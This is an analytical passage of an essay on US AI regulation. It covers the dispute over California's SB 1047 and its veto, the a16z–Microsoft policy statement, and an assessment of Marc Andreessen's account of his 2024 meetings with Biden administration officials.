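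Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, and that his bill was narrower than that law. a16z answered that software contracts often prevent customers from suing over purely financial losses. This is true, but the victims of a cyberattack on a water system would usually have no contract with the AI developer. Still, the extent of a developer's liability to strangers when a criminal uses its model is uncertain, and Anthropic favored the bill partly because it would clarify this. The bill could hardly have made developers more careful without adding to their existing liability.

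Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and by early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released open models that outperformed Meta's anyway. The bill might have made the American position worse, but it was not the main reason American open models fell behind.

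a16z's broadest objection was that the law should punish misuse and leave models alone. Its letter noted that making biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks were already crimes. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for every accident in a car that its owner has modified. Carmakers do, however, face liability when they fail to take reasonable care over foreseeable dangers, so he was asking for more protection than they have.

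Whether to regulate models or their uses depends largely on the kind of harm. If a bank uses AI to reject loan applicants unfairly, the state can find the bank, fine it and make it pay the applicants. If an attacker abroad uses AI to cut off a city's water, California may never catch the attacker, who could not pay for the damage anyway. The developer may be the only company able to reduce the risk beforehand. Meta and a16z both argued, however, that no accepted safety tests existed, so developers would not know what reasonable care required. Wiener's bill let developers write their own protocols, which gave them flexibility but left courts to decide later whether the protocols were good enough.

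### What the August amendments changed

Wiener announced major amendments on August 15, when the bill passed a key committee. He removed the perjury penalty, changed the legal standard for developers and dropped a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The table compares the objections in a16z's August 2 letter with the text that passed.

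| a16z's objection | Final text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Executives must certify risks under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs a statement, with no perjury penalty | Yes |
| "Reasonable assurance" is too vague | Developers must take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law | Partly |
| Fine-tuning counts whatever it costs | It counts only above $10 million | Yes |
| A new division can widen the definition at will | An existing agency updates the computing thresholds, a new board approves them, and the dollar tests remain | Mostly |
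| Rivals can obtain confidential protocols through public records requests | Unredacted protocols and audits are exempt from such requests | Yes |
| The shutdown duty extends to copies outside the developer's control | It covers only models the developer controls | Yes |
| Open-weight developers answer for what others do | They must still take reasonable care over modified versions | No |
| The law regulates models instead of uses | It still does | No |

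Read literally, the bill's final text counted a fine-tuned copy of a model as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have left out nearly all the versions that hobbyists and startups make from open-weight models. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a cautious developer would not have relied on it. The bill separately required developers to plan for unsafe modifications of their models.

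The amendments won over few opponents. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that they were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. Four days after the committee vote, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on behalf of a business coalition, said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix it. In September, the National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of venture firms, asked Newsom to veto the bill (NVCA (2024)).

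### Where the companies stood

Most large AI companies fought SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if they wanted rules to shut out startups. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

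| Company or person | Date in 2024 | Position | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | June 19 | Against | "one of the most anti-competitive proposals I've seen in a long time" (Midha) |
| a16z | August 2 | Against | "will hinder innovation and investment" |
| Meta | June | Against | would "deter AI innovation in California" |
| Google | By August 12 | Against | would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI |
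| OpenAI | August 21 | Against | "respectfully opposing SB 1047" |
| Anthropic | July 23 | For, if amended | Asked for a focus on companies that cause catastrophes |
| Anthropic | August 21 | Cautiously for | "its benefits likely outweigh its costs" |
| Elon Musk | August 26 | For | California "should probably pass" the bill |

a16z's letter is itself evidence against the charge of capture. In it the firm told Wiener that his bill had drawn objections from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". If so, the major developers had not written it to suit themselves. The two supporters were challengers to Google and Meta, and a16z had invested in one of them, Musk's xAI. Both expected to train models large enough for the bill to cover.

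OpenAI's letter praises Biden's order and endorses a bill to give the federal AI Safety Institute backing from Congress, so one could still defend Andreessen's theory by saying that the incumbents were waiting to shape a better rule at the federal level. But that would be an argument about a future law, not SB 1047. Wiener complained that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since the letter mostly objects to the state acting at all.

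Anthropic fits the role of bootlegger better. It already had a safety protocol of the kind the bill required, and it told Newsom that some competitors had none, so the bill would have cost those competitors more. Anthropic also influenced the bill's text. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which backed the bill, lists the changes Anthropic sought in July, including removing the Frontier Model Division and references to perjury. Yet a16z had attacked the same two provisions, and removing them helped every developer the bill covered. Legislators did not adopt some of Anthropic's other requests, such as dropping the identity checks on cloud customers.

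One clause could have helped the leaders more directly. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how the developer's protocol compared with those of others with similarly powerful models. A newcomer would then have had to keep up with practices that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had chosen for themselves. The advantage would have been small, because the clause would not have affected a newcomer until it used more than $100 million of computing power.

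### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

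The second objection is close to a16z's view that the law should focus on uses. The first conflicts with a16z's position, because a law that followed it would also cover small models and therefore more small companies. Its criticism of compute thresholds has held up, since Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Newsom worried about innovation in general but did not mention startups, open-source models or regulatory capture.

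He also rejected two arguments that the bill's opponents had used. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", roughly the opposite of Horowitz's advice to regulate after something happens. He thought the state might well have to act alone if Congress did not, whereas OpenAI wanted to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government. He asked for a law based on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

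Axios reports that Newsom planned to work on this with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill and had founded World Labs, a startup that a16z had helped fund. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations". The bill would also have begun planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster to give researchers and startups cheap access to computing power, though only if the legislature funded it.

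### The statement with Microsoft

On November 1, 2024, four days before the presidential election, a16z published a joint policy statement with Microsoft, which was then worth about $3 trillion. *AI for startups*, by Andreessen, Horowitz and Microsoft's leaders, Satya Nadella and Brad Smith, declared that "Little Tech and Big Tech can work successfully together".

The four asked governments to regulate the misuse of AI, to adopt rules only when their benefits outweigh their costs, and to count the burden on startups among those costs. They wanted protection for open-source models, public data pools, and a reading of copyright law that lets AI learn from published work. They also asked the government to buy more technology from startups. Smith had supported a licensing system for AI in 2023, which made him a good example of Andreessen's bootlegger. A year later, he and Andreessen proposed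 that rules avoid "new barriers to business formation".

Some of these proposals would help small companies more than large ones. If AI developers had to pay publishers for training data, Microsoft could easily afford it and a ten-person startup could not. Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz can cooperate on particular policies without having the same interests, and they acknowledge that they "might not agree on everything".

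Even so, the statement is hard to reconcile with the Agenda that a16z had published four months earlier. In the Agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz described incumbents as companies that use government to block startups. The statement they signed with Microsoft never mentions incumbents or regulatory capture, and it presents Microsoft as another company that started small in a garage. It also describes AI infrastructure as an investment that "only a Big Tech company with our scope and size can afford". A startup that rents this infrastructure depends on Microsoft, which may also sell a competing product, but the statement does not discuss that problem. Of its proposals, only the one on government purchasing seems likely to have cost Microsoft any business.

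## November 2024 to January 2025: Andreessen's account of the White House meetings

On November 26, 2024, three weeks after Trump won the election, Andreessen explained his support for Trump to a much larger audience on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the world's most popular. He said Biden officials had described a plan to leave AI to a few companies under government control. He told the story again in December on "Honestly", the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast, and in January 2025 to Ross Douthat, a columnist at the New York Times. His account is the main evidence of what the officials said, and it changed somewhat between interviews.

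### The three main versions

Andreessen gave Joe Rogan a short, blunt account of the meetings. In the exchange that Legal Insurrection's *Tech Billionaire Tells Joe Rogan the Govt. Plan ‘to Control AI’* (2024) transcribes, he called them "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in". He said officials described plans for the government to completely regulate and control a small number of large companies. According to Andreessen, they told him not even to start startups, because the government would not permit them to succeed. He said there would be "two or three companies" and that the officials considered the matter finished. Inside Analysis transcribes the same exchange with an extra "Don't even bother" in the startup advice. The difference is trivial, but it shows that readers get the officials' words through both Andreessen's memory and someone else's transcription.

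Andreessen gave Weiss more detail. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), he dated the meetings to May and said officials had told him "flat out" not to fund AI startups. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) quotes him describing AI as "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". He added that the government would wrap these companies in a "cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they did.

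He also told Weiss about his objection that the mathematics of AI was already public. By his account, officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, and that "entire branches of physics basically went dark and didn't proceed". He said they told him they would do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if they decided they needed to.

Andreessen gave the most detail about who was there in the New York Times version, which Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* excerpts at length. He said that he and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024, could not see Biden, and met "very senior people in the White House, in the inner core". He said the officials described a national agenda for Biden's current term and a second one, with two or three large companies, direct government control and no startups. They also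 said that the days when people could "write code and release code on the internet" were over. When he and Horowitz asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, the officials answered with the comparison to physics.

On Lex Fridman's podcast that same month, Andreessen spoke more loosely of a "declared intent" to control AI the way he said the government had controlled social media and banks. That passage of the podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen* doesn't mention a meeting, a number of companies or physics, so the table compares the three fuller versions.

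| | Rogan, November 2024 | "Honestly", December 2024 | New York Times, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the meetings | "This spring" | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Who spoke | "They" | Unnamed officials | "Very senior people in the White House" |
| Companies that would remain | Two or three | Two or three big ones | Two or three large ones |
| Startups | Don't start them | Don't fund them | There will be none |
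| Classifying mathematics | Not in the quoted exchange | Possible, as with physics in the Cold War | Possible, as with physics in the Cold War |
| Quotation or paraphrase | Mixed: "they told us", but also "basically" | Mixed: "flat out", but also "basically" | Direct speech, as the officials' "response to us" |

### What stays constant and what changes

In each version of the story, officials told Andreessen in the spring of 2024 that two or three companies would remain, that the government would control them and that startups had no future in AI. He did not mention the threat to classify mathematics in the exchange with Rogan, but he had already mentioned it on his own podcast in July, so he did not invent it after the election.

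The advice about startups changes more. In the first version officials tell people not to start them, in the second they tell people not to fund them, and in the third they announce that there will be none. "Don't fund AI startups" might be a warning from someone who expects the big companies to win, while "there will be no start-ups" is a government policy. Andreessen told Rogan that officials would not "permit" startups to succeed, so he presented it as policy from the beginning. But he may have merged a prediction and a threat that he heard in the same conversation.

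Andreessen's description of the officials also varies. TechCrunch reports that on "Honestly" he complained of young staff who were "radicalized" and "out for blood". A month later he attributed the plan to the president's inner circle. Both can be true, since senior officials often defend policies that younger staff have drafted. But if it was a junior aide who said that startups would not be allowed, the remark would be weak evidence of a national agenda.

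Andreessen has said that he and Horowitz met Jeff Zients, Jake Sullivan and Gina Raimondo, but he does not attribute any of the quoted sentences to any one of them. He also never says which two or three companies the officials had in mind, what law would have let them ban the rest, or whether they showed him anything in writing. He told Rogan that they were "taking us through their plans", which could equally describe a presentation or a conversation.

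The dialogue in the Times version should not be taken as a verbatim record. Andreessen was recalling a conversation from eight months earlier, and people usually remember the gist of what they hear much better than the wording. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Richard Nixon's tapes with testimony about White House conversations by John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer. He found that Dean was right about the Watergate cover-up but often wrong about what people had said in a particular meeting. Andreessen could likewise be right that officials favored a few closely supervised companies but wrong about how absolute they were.

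He also mixes what officials said with what he concluded from other events. Before describing the meetings to Douthat, he says the administration tried to kill crypto through lawsuits and by pressing banks to close founders' accounts. He told Rogan that about 30 technology founders had lost their accounts in four years. He then tells Douthat that he saw the beginnings of "what we thought was going to be applied to A.I." Someone who expects such a campaign may interpret an official's remark about regulating large AI companies as the start of one.

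### Whether the meetings explain the endorsement

When Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" On "Honestly" he again gave the meetings as a main reason for his endorsement. But in July he had called Biden's proposed tax on unrealized gains "the final straw", and he did not announce his support until about two months after the May trip. In a January interview for the Hoover Institution, Peter Robinson asked him how a loyal Democrat had become a Trump supporter. Andreessen talked about activist employees and online censorship since 2013, and did not mention the meetings.

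Andreessen told Douthat that the threat to AI made the firm realize it had to get involved in politics. Horowitz had already announced in December 2023 that a16z would fund candidates, so the May meetings cannot have started that involvement. They could still have affected which presidential candidate he and Andreessen chose.

### What the government did to physics

The comparison that Andreessen attributes to officials has a real basis. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, however, "restricted data" was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. The term covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone, with no government money, would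 hold restricted data as soon as the design was on paper. Congress rewrote the law in 1954 to let private companies build reactors but kept this principle.

Some research did disappear from public view, and the clearest case came before the Cold War. In 1940, American physicists agreed among themselves to hold back papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. In early 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent *Physical Review* a report on their discovery of plutonium, but the journal did not publish it until 1946. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

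The best Cold War example is controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light atoms. The United States began a secret program in 1951, and the entire field was largely closed to outsiders until 1958, when the government opened the program to the world just before a conference in Geneva.

But neither field stopped. Secret fission research moved fast enough to produce a bomb by 1945, and government laboratories worked on fusion throughout the 1950s. Secrecy probably slowed both fields because researchers could not learn from outsiders, and the Geneva conference revealed that American, British and Soviet teams had been trying similar designs separately. It is therefore partly true that branches of physics "went dark", but wrong that they "didn't proceed".

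Most of physics stayed open, including much of nuclear physics. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, which explained the general science of the bomb and left out the engineering details. Maria Goeppert Mayer published her model of the structure of the atomic nucleus in 1949 while working part-time at Argonne, one of the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories. Physicists also published their 1955 discovery of the antiproton, made at a Berkeley accelerator that the commission paid for. The commission tried to keep secret what would help someone build a weapon, although the boundary was often disputed.

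Courts have never settled whether the government may apply this law to a private citizen who works only from public information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified material and interviews. A newspaper then published similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article. The episode shows that the law can block publication but can do little once several people have worked out the same thing.

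### Whether secrecy could work for AI

Much of "the math underneath AI" is old and simple enough to teach to undergraduates. The central step in training a model is to adjust each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the model's error:

new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error).

In gradient descent, a parameter of 2.0 with a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1 becomes 2.0 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 1.95. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described this method in 1847. Google researchers published the transformer, the design that most language models use, in 2017. The US government could not make any of this secret again, because people all over the world have copies of the paper, of programs that implement the design, and of models such as Llama and Mistral 7B.

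Biden also had no general power to classify private AI research. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. The executive order on classification, in force since 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. That could include AI work under a defense contract, but not a method that a startup invented with its investors' money. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventions, but only when someone applies for a patent. Congress would have had to pass a new law to treat AI research as the United States treated bomb designs, and researchers would have challenged that law as a restriction on free speech.

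Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, is a closer precedent than physics. In 1978 the National Security Agency had the Patent Office place a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had invented. The government withdrew the order within months, after public protests. That same year three researchers at MIT published RSA, an encryption method that became a foundation of internet security. The government restricted exports of strong encryption software until about 2000, but it did not stop universities from studying the mathematics.

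Secrecy could be more effective for methods that nobody has published yet. AI companies already keep some of their work secret for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and details of how it was trained. Kaplan later said that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, which suggests that such unpublished knowledge is valuable. If only two or three companies were training frontier models, the government could require their staff to hold security clearances and forbid them to publish. Startups could still use everything that was public, but they would fall behind if the important discoveries stayed secret.

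The officials' reply, as Andreessen reports it, was also conditional. He had asked how the government could control AI, and they told him what it would do "if" it needed to. That would alarm an investor in open-source AI, and it suggests that someone had at least thought about the idea. But the officials were making a claim about what the government could do, which was mistaken about published mathematics, and their reply does not show that anyone was preparing to do it.

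### How the story spread

The Rogan version spread first as a short clip. Power Line, a conservative blog, reproduces a November 27 post on X in which an account called Geiger Capital introduced the clip by saying that the administration had wanted to control AI with "government regulatory capture", and compared this to the methods of the Chinese Communist Party. Andreessen does not use the term "regulatory capture" in Legal Insurrection's transcript of the exchange. Yet in columns for Legal Insurrection and the Washington Examiner (*Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*), Elizabeth Stauffer put a very similar phrase in quotation marks, as part of what officials had told him. Readers could easily conclude that the White House had described its own plan as regulatory capture.

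Stauffer also wrote that Andreessen had walked out of the meeting and endorsed Trump, though the endorsement came two months later. She acknowledged that Andreessen's account was one man's perspective and that Rogan had asked few follow-up questions. She believed him anyway because of what she saw as the Democrats' record of seeking control over people and information. Even if she describes that record fairly, it is not evidence of what happened at the May meeting.

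The writer at Power Line, also a conservative, was less convinced. After watching the whole podcast, he found Andreessen's account "not at all clear", wondered who had laid out such a plan, and thought it unlikely that anyone had. Stauffer complained that the revelation "flew largely under the radar" when it should have been front-page news. The business press covered the interviews, but not always because of the revelation. The headlines on Fortune's *Marc Andreessen* page lead with his remark that Silicon Valley now had two kinds of dinner parties, and with the fact that he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida.

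TechCrunch covered the "Honestly" interview on December 14 and noted that nobody outside the meetings knew whom Andreessen had met or how those people remembered the conversation. Andreessen was by then helping Trump's team interview candidates for government jobs, so he had an interest in discrediting the policy they would replace. Sam Altman, who had his own meetings with the administration, later disputed the account, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration*.

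### What the story added to the case against AI rules

Until then, a16z had argued mainly about the effects of AI rules. That argument had a weakness, because Biden's reporting requirement and SB 1047 both exempted nearly every startup. According to Andreessen, however, officials had privately said that startups would not exist. If that was true, each reporting requirement looked like a first step, even though the text of Biden's order was mild. People who accepted his account no longer needed to show that a rule would harm small companies, because they believed they knew the intent behind it.

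But this story differs from the one Andreessen told in 2023 and the one he and Horowitz told in the Agenda, in which large companies seek the rules. In his account of the meetings, the officials have a plan for the companies, and he does not say that Google, Microsoft or OpenAI had asked for it. Even if every word is accurate, he is therefore describing something closer to state control than to regulatory capture.

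The plan might still have served incumbents. For much of the twentieth century, the telephone company AT&T had a near-monopoly in the United States while regulators set its prices and limited the businesses it could enter, and its shareholders did well for decades. The two or three AI companies might have accepted a similar bargain, since in the "Honestly" version the government promises to protect them from competition, or they might have hated it because officials would have dictated what they did. Which is more likely depends on terms that Andreessen does not report.

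Andreessen also says little about AI safety in his account. He told Douthat that the officials' motive was political control, to make sure that AI produced no hate speech or misinformation, and The Free Press advertised the "Honestly" episode with his view that AI censorship is "a million times more dangerous" than censorship of social media. In these versions, the officials never mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape human control, the dangers for which Biden's order required reports. People who cite the meetings as proof that safety rules were a cover for protecting incumbents are therefore adding both the safety rules and the incumbents' role to his account.

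David Sacks later connected Andreessen's account to a specific company, Anthropic. In March 2026, after Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the "Honestly" clip circulated again, and Sacks replied "True". MRC Free Speech America reports that he also linked Biden's AI staff to Anthropic. Such a link could explain why the staff and the company agreed about AI risk, but it would not show that Anthropic asked anyone in 2024 to shut out startups.

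## What supports and what contradicts Andreessen's account

Andreessen almost certainly met Biden officials. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a New York Times podcast episode, Klein (2025) played a recording of Andreessen's story to Ben Buchanan, the former top AI adviser in the Biden White House. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once. The dispute is about what officials said in such meetings and what they meant.

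### A plan, a prediction or an emergency power

Andreessen says officials announced a plan for the government to control two or three large AI companies and stop anyone else from competing with them. Officials might instead have predicted that the best models would soon cost so much to train that only two or three companies could afford it, whatever the government did. Or they might have described emergency powers to restrict AI if it became as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

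An official with any of these in mind could have predicted that AI would come down to two or three companies, and a listener who already feared a cartel could have heard that as a threat. TechCrunch writes that Andreessen "walked away believing" officials endorsed government control of AI, which leaves open how much of this they said outright. The officials could also have both made a prediction and described emergency powers in the same meeting.

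| What officials may have meant | What this implies for startups | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The government will not allow them | A draft licensing law, a legal opinion, a list of chosen companies |
| A prediction | They cannot afford to train the best models | Cost forecasts, and policies meant to offset the advantage of size |
| Emergency powers | The government could restrict them if the danger grew | Scenario exercises, studies of legal authority, officials who say "if" |

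### What Horowitz said in July 2024

The earliest detailed account comes from the founders' podcast of July 16, 2024, about two months after the meetings and four months before Andreessen told the story to Joe Rogan. Horowitz named Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo among the officials he and Andreessen had met, but did not say whether they had met the three together or which of the three had talked about startups.

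In Techdirt's transcript, Horowitz next talks about the "inner core" of the White House, a phrase Andreessen also used six months later. Horowitz complained that officials thought they knew that startups would not be important and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". The belief he described was about what companies would be able to do, so it sounds much more like a prediction than a plan.

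Andreessen's rebuttal also fits the view that the officials were making a prediction rather than a threat. He said they had apparently never heard of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. A small company can get much of a large model's ability this way for a fraction of the cost. This is a sensible reply to a prediction that startups will run out of money, but it would not answer a threat to ban them.

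Andreessen told his story about classifying mathematics in the same episode, so the founders were already describing both a forecast and a threat in July. Horowitz may have summarized loosely and left out the worst of what he had heard. He also witnessed the meetings, but he is hardly an independent source, since he shares Andreessen's investments and the two had weeks to discuss what happened.

The prediction would have been a reasonable one in 2024. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that year that the cost of training the most expensive models had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. A run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $139 million at the prices used earlier. If the largest runs started at that price and the trend continued, they would cost

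$139 million × 2.4³ ≈ $1.9 billion after three years, and

$139 million × 2.4⁵ ≈ $11 billion after five.

The $6 billion that xAI raised in May 2024 would have paid for three training runs at $1.9 billion each, but not for one at $11 billion. An official who had seen such a forecast might well have told two investors that startups had no future at the frontier, and might have meant it as advice.

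Horowitz's objection looked better six months later, when DeepSeek released a strong model that appeared to have cost much less than its American rivals. Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, argued that DeepSeek had shown the giant companies to be unnecessary. When Klein asked Buchanan about her argument, he disagreed. He expected the most advanced models to keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, with cheaper versions of the same abilities following some time later. On that view, startups can use distillation to build good products but not the most advanced models.

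Andreessen's feelings about the trip may also have affected his memory. Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025) reports that he said his political shift crystallized after Biden snubbed him at the White House. Jason Calacanis, another technology investor, gave a similar explanation for Silicon Valley's anger in an interview that Techdirt quotes: "Because Biden didn't return their calls." Feeling slighted would not by itself make Andreessen's account of the conversation inaccurate, but it could have made him less likely to give the other side the benefit of the doubt.

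### Visitor records and missing documents

The Biden administration published White House visitor records, which usually give the visitor's name, the time and the person visited. A record could therefore confirm the date of a meeting and suggest who was there. The White House's *July 2024 Visitor Logs Records Posted* (2024) put the total at 1,742,627 records by November 29, 2024, including 89,356 for July. With the same delay of about four months, the May records would have come out around the end of September, two months before Andreessen spoke to Rogan. The press coverage of his account doesn't appear to cite any of these records.

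An entry in the White House visitor logs would not settle much, because it would not show whether the officials had announced a plan or made a prediction. A missing entry would also prove little, because the White House reserved the right to withhold records of some sensitive meetings, and its logs do not cover visits to other buildings, such as Raimondo's Commerce Department.

The White House (2023) listed Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo among the participants in Harris's May 2023 meeting with AI chief executives. The officials whom Horowitz named had therefore met the leading AI companies a year before they met a16z, though this early access does not show that they promised those companies protection.

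No recording, notes or slides from Andreessen's meetings have become public. Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo do not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the meetings. If an official was only speculating aloud, nothing might ever have been written down. But a plan to close an industry to new companies would have needed lawyers, a draft bill and an agency to enforce it, and many people would have known about it.

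The Trump administration has had the Commerce Department's files since January 2025 and would have liked to embarrass its predecessor, so the lack of documents counts for more than it otherwise would. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that officials had a real plan and that they only made a loose remark. If there was a plan, assume a 60% chance that a document or another witness would have surfaced by now. If there was only a remark, assume a 5% chance that something would have surfaced and made it look like a plan. The chance of a plan, given that nothing has surfaced, is

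(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30%.

If the chance of a leak was only 20%, the answer is about 46%, so the absence of a leak barely matters. A 20% chance is more plausible for an idea that a few advisers had discussed than for the settled national agenda Andreessen describes. Some evidence may also still be unavailable, because White House records go to the National Archives when a president leaves office, and the public cannot request Biden's until January 2030.

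### Altman's denial

Bari Weiss asked Altman about Andreessen's account on her podcast "Honestly" later in December 2024. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him as replying, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." Altman said he had been in a room with the administration and other companies, but nobody had proposed letting only a few companies build AI on condition that they obeyed the government. He doubted the administration was competent enough to carry out such a scheme.

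Altman was not at Andreessen's meetings and cannot know what officials said there. But his denial is some evidence that officials were not arranging the deal with industry, because OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of the two or three companies and he would probably have known. Andreessen does not claim that the companies had agreed to anything, but a government that meant to "wrap" them in a cocoon would have had to tell them at some stage.

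Altman also had an obvious reason to deny Andreessen's account. OpenAI's competitors already accused the company of seeking rules that would keep them out, and agreeing with Andreessen would have confirmed the charge. On the other hand, Trump was about to take office, and Altman had little to gain by defending Biden's officials. He called the administration "not that effective", though he praised Raimondo.

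He told Weiss that regulation that put smaller companies at a disadvantage would be a real mistake, and that safety guardrails should affect only OpenAI and "a small handful of others". If officials had told Andreessen something similar, he could have mistaken a plan to regulate only two or three companies, which startups should welcome, for a plan to allow only two or three, which should alarm them. In the version Andreessen gave the New York Times, the officials say the government will do both.

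### What former officials have said

Buchanan has come closer than any other former official to answering Andreessen on the record. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)* reports that he "sidesteps a direct yes or no", and the podcast's transcript supports this. When Klein asked whether he had been part of the conversation in the recording, Buchanan said he didn't know exactly, but had met Andreessen once. Klein then asked whether the recording described that meeting fairly. Buchanan replied that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition, then turned to the administration's record.

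Buchanan's answer is weak evidence that something awkward came up, but it doesn't show whether that was a threat. If he remembered nothing like what Andreessen described, he could easily have denied it outright. However, he may not have been at the meeting in question, and a careful former official might avoid contradicting someone else's account of a private conversation.

Buchanan, a senior adviser to the administration, said that "structural dynamics related to scaling laws" would force the industry toward big companies. Scaling laws are the observed patterns by which models improve as developers use more computing power and data. His statement publicly confirms much of what Horowitz said in July 2024 that the White House believed, though Buchanan also said the administration had in many respects pushed against this shift.

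Buchanan cited three measures as evidence of that policy: the competition section of Biden's AI order, White House budget office guidance encouraging agencies to buy AI from many different vendors, and provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. A section on competition is easy to write, and none of these measures made it much cheaper to train a frontier model. Still, it would be odd for an administration that wanted no startups to produce them.

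Buchanan also denied that the leading laboratories had asked for the order's reporting requirement. He said they "never knew that was coming", that some were unhappy about it, and that it really applied only to the top couple of labs. Given the earlier voluntary commitments, the subject of the reports probably surprised no one, but the labs could have agreed to test their models without asking for a legal duty to hand over the results.

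Klein, who had talked to many people in the administration, said he had heard AI safety advocates, though not necessarily Biden officials, argue that the government would eventually have to control the most powerful models and could not let anyone run them at home. This is secondhand, but Klein has no investments to protect in the dispute. Andreessen may have heard an argument then circulating in Washington and mistaken it for settled policy.

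Buchanan's independence is open to question. Klein introduced him in March 2025 as someone who was not working for an AI company. The Semafor article *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Buchanan was advising Anthropic by the end of May. He may have had no arrangement with the company when he spoke to Klein, but he was still defending his own work.

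### Nuclear physics and planning for emergencies

Former officials' public remarks make it quite believable that someone in the White House compared AI to Cold War physics. When Sullivan presented Biden's national security strategy for AI in October 2024, he discussed how AI differed from earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons and space flight (Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). Buchanan made a similar comparison when speaking to Klein. He said military funding for the early development of nuclear weapons, radar and GPS had given the government an understanding of those technologies and the ability to shape them, neither of which it had "by default" with AI.

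Both men used the comparison to explain how little control the government had. In an interview three days before he left office, Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that private companies were developing AI outside government and its system of security clearances. He was still describing private control as a fact eight months after officials had supposedly told a16z that the matter was settled. Andreessen could reply that people who regret their lack of control often want more of it, and Buchanan's "by default" leaves room for change.

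There is also evidence that Sullivan planned for emergencies. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 he brought government agencies together for an AI planning exercise, run from the White House Situation Room. National security staff routinely work through unlikely disasters and ask what powers the president would have. An official used to this could tell a visitor that the government had classified physics before and could do something similar again, without intending to do so that year.

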